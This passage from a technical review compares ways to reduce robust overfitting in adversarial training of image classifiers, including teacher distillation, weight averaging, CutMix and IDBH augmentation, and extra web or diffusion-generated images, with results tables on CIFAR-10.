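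The main drawback is having to train each teacher first. Dong, Liu and Shang also point out that tuning corrects the labels only on average, so the label for an individual image can still be wrong.

### Why a more robust teacher can make a worse student

Training a network to imitate the most robust teacher available, rather than a copy of itself, often backfires. *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation* tests two public robust networks as teachers, using five distillation methods. One teacher is a 70-layer Wide ResNet trained with 100 million generated images. The other is a smaller Wide ResNet whose predictions on hard training images are much less confident.

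Entropy measures the uncertainty of a network's prediction. It is zero when the network gives one class a probability of 1, and about 2.3 when it spreads its prediction evenly over ten classes. On training images that the student network can't learn to classify robustly, the larger teacher's average entropy was 0.059, roughly the same as putting 99% on one class. The smaller teacher's was 1.882, roughly the same as an even split among six or seven classes. The table gives averages over the five methods, with accuracy in per cent and the gap and drop in percentage points.

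| Teacher | Clean, end | AutoAttack, end | Gap at end | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confident on hard images | 84.33 | 40.68 | 53.2 | 7.2 |
| Uncertain on hard images | 85.10 | 50.59 | 28.1 | 0.5 |

Students of the confident teacher overfitted about as badly as networks from plain adversarial training. The choice of distillation method mattered much less than the choice of teacher. Across methods, the drop was 5.1 to 8.0 points with the confident teacher and 0.3 to 0.7 points with the uncertain one.

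The proposed reason is a mismatch in capacity. A large teacher can classify some images using features that a small student can't represent. If the teacher's label for such an image is confident, the student can match it only by memorising the noise in that image, just as with a one-hot label. An uncertain label doesn't require this memorisation. For example, if there are two classes and the label gives each 50%, a student that can't represent the relevant feature already matches the label by predicting 50% for each.

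The paper proves this for a two-layer student whose weights cannot pick up the feature. It also supports the account with a CIFAR-10 experiment that replaced up to 20% of the learnable training images with unlearnable ones. As the share of unlearnable images grew, robust test accuracy fell under both plain adversarial training and training with the confident teacher. With the uncertain teacher, it held steady even at 20%, and robust training accuracy levelled off below 100%, as would be expected if the student did not learn the hard images.

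The two teachers differ in more than entropy, so the table alone doesn't isolate the effect of entropy. But the same pattern held across a wider collection of public networks. Students were more robust when the teacher had higher entropy on the hard images, and tended to be less robust when the teacher itself was more robust.

A suitable teacher therefore depends on the student. Every network in the study failed to learn some images, but the number varied from network to network. MobileNet-V2, a small network, failed to learn 8,979, and a 34-layer Wide ResNet failed to learn 1,559. The teacher's training also matters. In self-distillation, a teacher from the best checkpoint reduced overfitting, but one from the last checkpoint made it worse, so the method still relies on early stopping to select the teacher.

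### Averaging the weights

Weight averaging keeps a second copy of the weights, θ', and moves it slightly towards the latest weights θ after every update:

θ' ← τ·θ' + (1 − τ)·θ

Training continues as usual, and only the averaged copy makes predictions at the end. The average reaches back roughly 1/(1 − τ) updates, where τ is the decay rate. *Improving Robust Generalization by Direct PAC-Bayesian Bound Minimization* (2022) gives 0.995 as a common value for τ, which corresponds to about 200 updates.

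*Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples* reports that weight averaging raised the robust accuracy of a Wide ResNet on CIFAR-10 by 1.41 points, compared with 1.11 points from switching to TRADES. Averaging requires hardly any computation. The averaged network also stayed near its peak for about 25 epochs, so choosing the right checkpoint mattered less.

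Weight averaging delays robust overfitting but doesn't prevent it. Rebuffi, Gowal and colleagues (2021), in *Data Augmentation Can Improve Robustness*, found that the averaged network's robust accuracy also declined after the learning rate cut, because older weights gradually lose their share of the average. Their networks trained for about 133 epochs after the cut, with an averaging decay of τ = 0.999 and about 98 updates per epoch, so by the end, weights from before the cut made up about two millionths of the average.

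### Why cutout and mixup failed at first

Data augmentation alters the training images at random, so the network rarely trains on exactly the same image twice. Rice and colleagues found that neither cutout nor mixup beat early stopping. But their baseline already included augmentation, because adversarial training on CIFAR-10 normally shifts and crops each image at random. Rebuffi and colleagues found that a Wide ResNet reached 53.66% robust accuracy with random crops and only 42.27% without any augmentation. The cutout and mixup results therefore show only that heavier augmentation added little to the standard shifts and crops.

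Rebuffi and colleagues suspected that heavier augmentation had underperformed because it was not combined with weight averaging. On its own, mixup prevented robust accuracy from falling late in training, but accuracy peaked lower than with random crops. With weight averaging, mixup did better than random crops. Its robust accuracy kept rising and ended higher, while accuracy with random crops slowly declined.

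Rebuffi and colleagues got the best results from CutMix, which pastes a rectangle from one training image into another. The table gives the robust accuracy, in per cent, of a 28-layer Wide ResNet under AutoAttack combined with another strong attack. All the networks used early stopping. The CutMix figure without averaging follows from a comparison that Rebuffi and colleagues make with a pair of networks.

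| Augmentation | Without weight averaging | With weight averaging | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42.27 | 49.74 | 7.5 |
| Random crops | 53.66 | 54.44 | 0.8 |
| CutMix | 52.5 | 57.50 | 5.0 |

Without averaging, CutMix was about a point worse than random crops, as the earlier studies would suggest, but with averaging it was three points better.

Their explanation is that averaging works like a vote among checkpoints, which helps most if the checkpoints are equally good but make different mistakes. Three checkpoints from one CutMix run made roughly the same number of errors, but of the 10,000 test images, each got an average of 888 wrong that the other two got right. With random crops, robust overfitting makes the later checkpoints worse, so including more of them eventually lowers the averaged model's robust accuracy. Robust accuracy peaked at τ = 0.9925 with random crops, but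 with CutMix it kept improving as τ increased.

Training two CutMix networks and averaging their predictions gave 56.35%, nearly four points more than one network, which supports the idea of a vote. But the network in the first row of the table, trained without augmentation, should overfit the most, yet it gained the most from averaging. That doesn't fit the claim that averaging helps most when there is little overfitting.

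The type of augmentation also matters. Mixup improved on random crops by only 0.9 points. Rebuffi and colleagues suggest that blending two whole images destroys fine detail, while pasting or covering a patch preserves the detail elsewhere. Strong blending also makes the task so difficult that the network underfits. Mixup worked best when it barely changed the images, while cutout and CutMix worked best with patches 20 pixels wide in 32-by-32 images. CutMix usually blends the two labels in proportion to the area of each image, and these softer labels could explain part of its benefit. They can't explain all of it, because cutout doesn't change the labels and also gave a clear improvement with averaging.

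CutMix with averaging improved robustness by at least 2.9 points in Wide ResNets of every size tested, and by 1.8 points in a ResNet-18. The ResNet-18's clean accuracy fell from 83.12% to 80.57%, perhaps because the smaller network had less capacity to fit the altered images. The gain was only half a point on SVHN, where an image may contain several digits and a pasted patch can cover the labeled one.

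### Augmentation without weight averaging

Li and Spratling (2023), in *Data Augmentation Alone Can Improve Adversarial Training*, argue that well-designed augmentation works without weight averaging. They attribute its success to hardness, which is how difficult the altered images are to classify, and diversity, which is how much the alterations vary. Cutout and mixup each repeat a single kind of alteration. Li and Spratling's method, IDBH, combines a more varied way of cropping and shifting images with changes in colour and shape and the random erasing of patches.

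*Revisiting and Advancing Adversarial Training Through A Simple Baseline* reports that with IDBH, accuracy under AutoAttack fell from 50.66% at the best checkpoint to 50.00% at the end of training, while clean accuracy rose from 84.64% to 85.59%. Plain adversarial training typically loses five or six points of robust accuracy, far more than the 0.7 points lost here. When the researchers used IDBH within their own recipe, which replaces the usual loss with a rescaled squared error, robust accuracy peaked at 51.54% at the very end of training.

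These results are compatible with the failures of cutout and mixup. Each had reduced the drop in the experiments by Rice and colleagues, so a more varied mixture could plausibly remove most of what remained. Random erasing is much like cutout, which suggests that cutout was too limited on its own rather than unsuited to adversarial training.

### Extra images without labels

New images offer more variety than altered copies of old ones. Carmon, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019) used pseudo-labelling to add 500,000 images from 80 Million Tiny Images, a collection of small pictures from the web. They also proved, in a simple model with normally distributed data, that unlabelled examples can make up for the shortage of data in robust learning, so that it needs no more labelled examples than ordinary learning does.

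In *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples*, training with the same 500,000 images raised the robust accuracy of a Wide ResNet from 50.80% to 58.41%. Both networks were stopped early, so the 7.6-point gain is in addition to any gain from early stopping. It is several times larger than the gain from label smoothing or weight averaging in comparable networks.

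More images help only if they resemble the original classes. The researchers ranked web images by how confidently a classifier assigned them to a CIFAR-10 class, then kept the top 200,000, 500,000 or one million. Robust accuracy was 57.29%, 59.12% and 58.89% respectively. Doubling the number of images from 500,000 to one million brought no benefit, and the slight decline is within the normal variation between runs. Raising the extra images' share of each training batch from 50% to 70% had a larger effect, adding about a percentage point.

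### Generated images

When no suitable web images exist for a dataset, a generative model can produce new images from the original training set alone. Early in 2021, *Fixing Data Augmentation to Improve Adversarial Robustness* (2021) noted little or no evidence that such models could help against adversarial examples. Later that year, *Improving Robustness using Generated Data* (2021) reported 66.10% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 using generated images and no outside data. Even unrealistic images made by random sampling improved robustness, so part of the benefit may come from making memorisation harder rather than from new information about the classes.

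Wang, Pang and colleagues (2023), in *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training*, tested whether better image generators would make networks more robust. They replaced the generator used in earlier studies with a newer diffusion model, which turns random noise into an image step by step. Images from the two generators look equally good to the eye, but the newer ones score better on a standard measure of image quality. With one million images, 800 epochs and the same 28-layer Wide ResNet, robust accuracy rose from 60.73% in the earlier work to 63.96%.

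The table shows their clean accuracy and accuracy under AutoAttack, in per cent, for each number of images. Every epoch has 50,000 images, most of them generated, so adding generated images doesn't make an epoch longer.

| Wide ResNet | Generated images | Epochs | Clean | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 28 layers | 1 million | 400 | 91.12 | 63.35 |
| 28 layers | 1 million | 800 | 91.43 | 63.96 |
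| 28 layers | 50 million | 1,600 | 92.27 | 67.17 |
| 28 layers | 20 million | 2,400 | 92.44 | 67.31 |
| 70 layers | 1 million | 400 | 91.98 | 65.54 |
| 70 layers | 5 million | 800 | 92.58 | 67.92 |
| 70 layers | 50 million | 2,000 | 93.25 | 70.69 |

The networks that used more images usually trained for longer too, so the table can't show exactly how much the images contributed. Doubling the training time with one million images added only 0.6 points to the 28-layer network, which suggests most of the later gain came from the additional images. The network that used 20 million images and trained for 2,400 epochs matched the one that used 50 million and trained for 1,600, so beyond about 20 million, more images may matter less than longer training.

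The generator's training data also matters. On Tiny-ImageNet, robust accuracy was 21.56% without generated images, 23.40% with images from a generator trained only on Tiny-ImageNet, and 31.30% with images from one trained on the much larger ImageNet. The ImageNet generator adds information from outside the Tiny-ImageNet training set, so its result isn't a fair measure of what generated images can do alone.

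### Does the drop disappear as data grows?

With 500,000 extra images, the drop in robust test accuracy is already small or absent. Rebuffi and colleagues plotted this accuracy during training and found that overfitting vanished. Stutz and colleagues' results with extra data also show no drop. Rice and colleagues measured one, but it was mostly noise.

Wang, Pang and colleagues likewise conclude that their generated images eliminate robust overfitting. One reason is probably that training uses each generated image so few times. The run with 50 million generated images drew from them 40,000 times per epoch and about 80 million times in total, or less than twice per image on average. It used each original image about 400 times, more than an ordinary 200-epoch run does. Repeating the original images therefore isn't enough to cause overfitting when most of each batch is new.

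Extra data does more than prevent late overfitting. Robustness keeps improving well beyond the amount of data needed to eliminate the drop. In the 28-layer network, adding more data after the drop had gone raised the best checkpoint's robust accuracy from 63.96% to 67.17%.

### The networks at the top of the leaderboard

RobustBench is a public leaderboard that ranks networks by their accuracy under AutoAttack. In February 2023, the networks of Wang, Pang and colleagues had the highest robust accuracy in the three settings below, even though some earlier entries had used real images from outside the training set. All the networks are 70-layer Wide ResNets, and the figures are percentage accuracy under AutoAttack.

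| Dataset and budget | Previous best without outside images | Previous best with outside images | Wang, Pang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞, 8/255 | 66.11 | 66.58 | 70.69 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2, 128/255 | 80.42 | 82.32 | 84.86 |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞, 8/255 | 34.64 | 36.88 | 42.67 |

This is a ranking from 2023, and newer networks may since have overtaken these.

The three new networks combine TRADES, weight averaging, 50 million generated images and SiLU. Their success isn't evidence for SiLU in particular, because the earlier entries they are compared with use the same activation but different images. Plain SiLU did worse than ReLU in another Wide ResNet trained with generated images.

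### Comparing the remedies

Stutz and colleagues come closest to a controlled comparison, because they tested several remedies on CIFAR-10 with otherwise similar training. When training was stopped early, SiLU and adversarial weight perturbation (AWP) each raised robust accuracy by about one point, and extra images raised it by 5.7. AWP and extra images removed nearly all of the drop, while SiLU removed about a quarter of it. The gap at the end of training shrank from 52.1 points to 11.2 with AWP and 5.7 with extra images, but grew slightly with SiLU.

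The next table covers more remedies but draws on separate studies, all on CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255. Where a cell has two figures, the first is without the remedy and the second is with it. Accuracy is in per cent, and the drop and gap are in percentage points. "AA" means AutoAttack or a similarly strong set of attacks, and a dash marks a missing figure.

| Remedy | Network and test | Best robust accuracy | Drop | Gap at end | Extra cost |
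|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early stopping | ResNet-18, PGD | Unchanged | Mostly avoided | Narrower | Held-out images and regular attacks on them |
| Low-curvature activation (SiLU) | ResNet-18, PGD | 51.1 → 49.4 | 1.8 → 0.5 | 33.2 → 7.2 | Almost none |
| AWP | ResNet-18, PGD | 52.8 → 55.4 | 8.4 → 0.7 | Narrower | About 8% more training time |
| Label smoothing | ResNet-18, AA | 48.5 → 49.2 | – | – | Almost none |
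| Distillation from a robust teacher, tuned | ResNet-18, AA | 47.4 → 49.1 | 5.9 → 0.3 | – | One more network to train |
| Two teachers with weight averaging | ResNet-18, AA | 47.4 → 50.0 | 5.9 → 0.1 | – | Two more networks to train |
| Weight averaging | Wide ResNet, AA | 50.8 → 52.2 | Delayed | – | A second copy of the weights |
| CutMix, added to weight averaging | Wide ResNet, AA | 54.4 → 57.5 | None visible | – | Very little |
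| IDBH augmentation | AA | 50.7 with IDBH | 0.7 with IDBH | – | Very little |
| 500,000 web images | Wide ResNet, AA | 50.8 → 58.4 | None visible | Narrower | Finding and labelling images; about a third more training time |
| One million generated images | Wide ResNet, AA | 54.4 → 63.4 | Reportedly none | – | Training a generator and producing the images |

The change within a row is more informative than a comparison between rows, because PGD gives higher accuracies than AutoAttack and a Wide ResNet is more robust than a ResNet-18 even without a remedy. The last row is less reliable than most because its two figures come from different studies, although both trained a 28-layer Wide ResNet with SiLU, TRADES and weight averaging for 400 epochs.

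Small differences in the training recipe can affect robust accuracy as much as a remedy does. Pang and colleagues found that the published settings for TRADES and those of Rice and colleagues differ in weight decay, the attack's random start and how batch normalisation behaves during the attack. In some of their experiments, these differences alone changed robust accuracy by about five points. A remedy can therefore look better than its competitors simply because the researchers who proposed it used a better training recipe.

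The gains in the table also can't be added together, because several remedies limit the same kind of memorisation. Weight averaging added 1.41 points to a network trained on CIFAR-10 alone, but only 0.73 points to one also trained on 500,000 extra images. With those images, label smoothing did not help at any tested setting.
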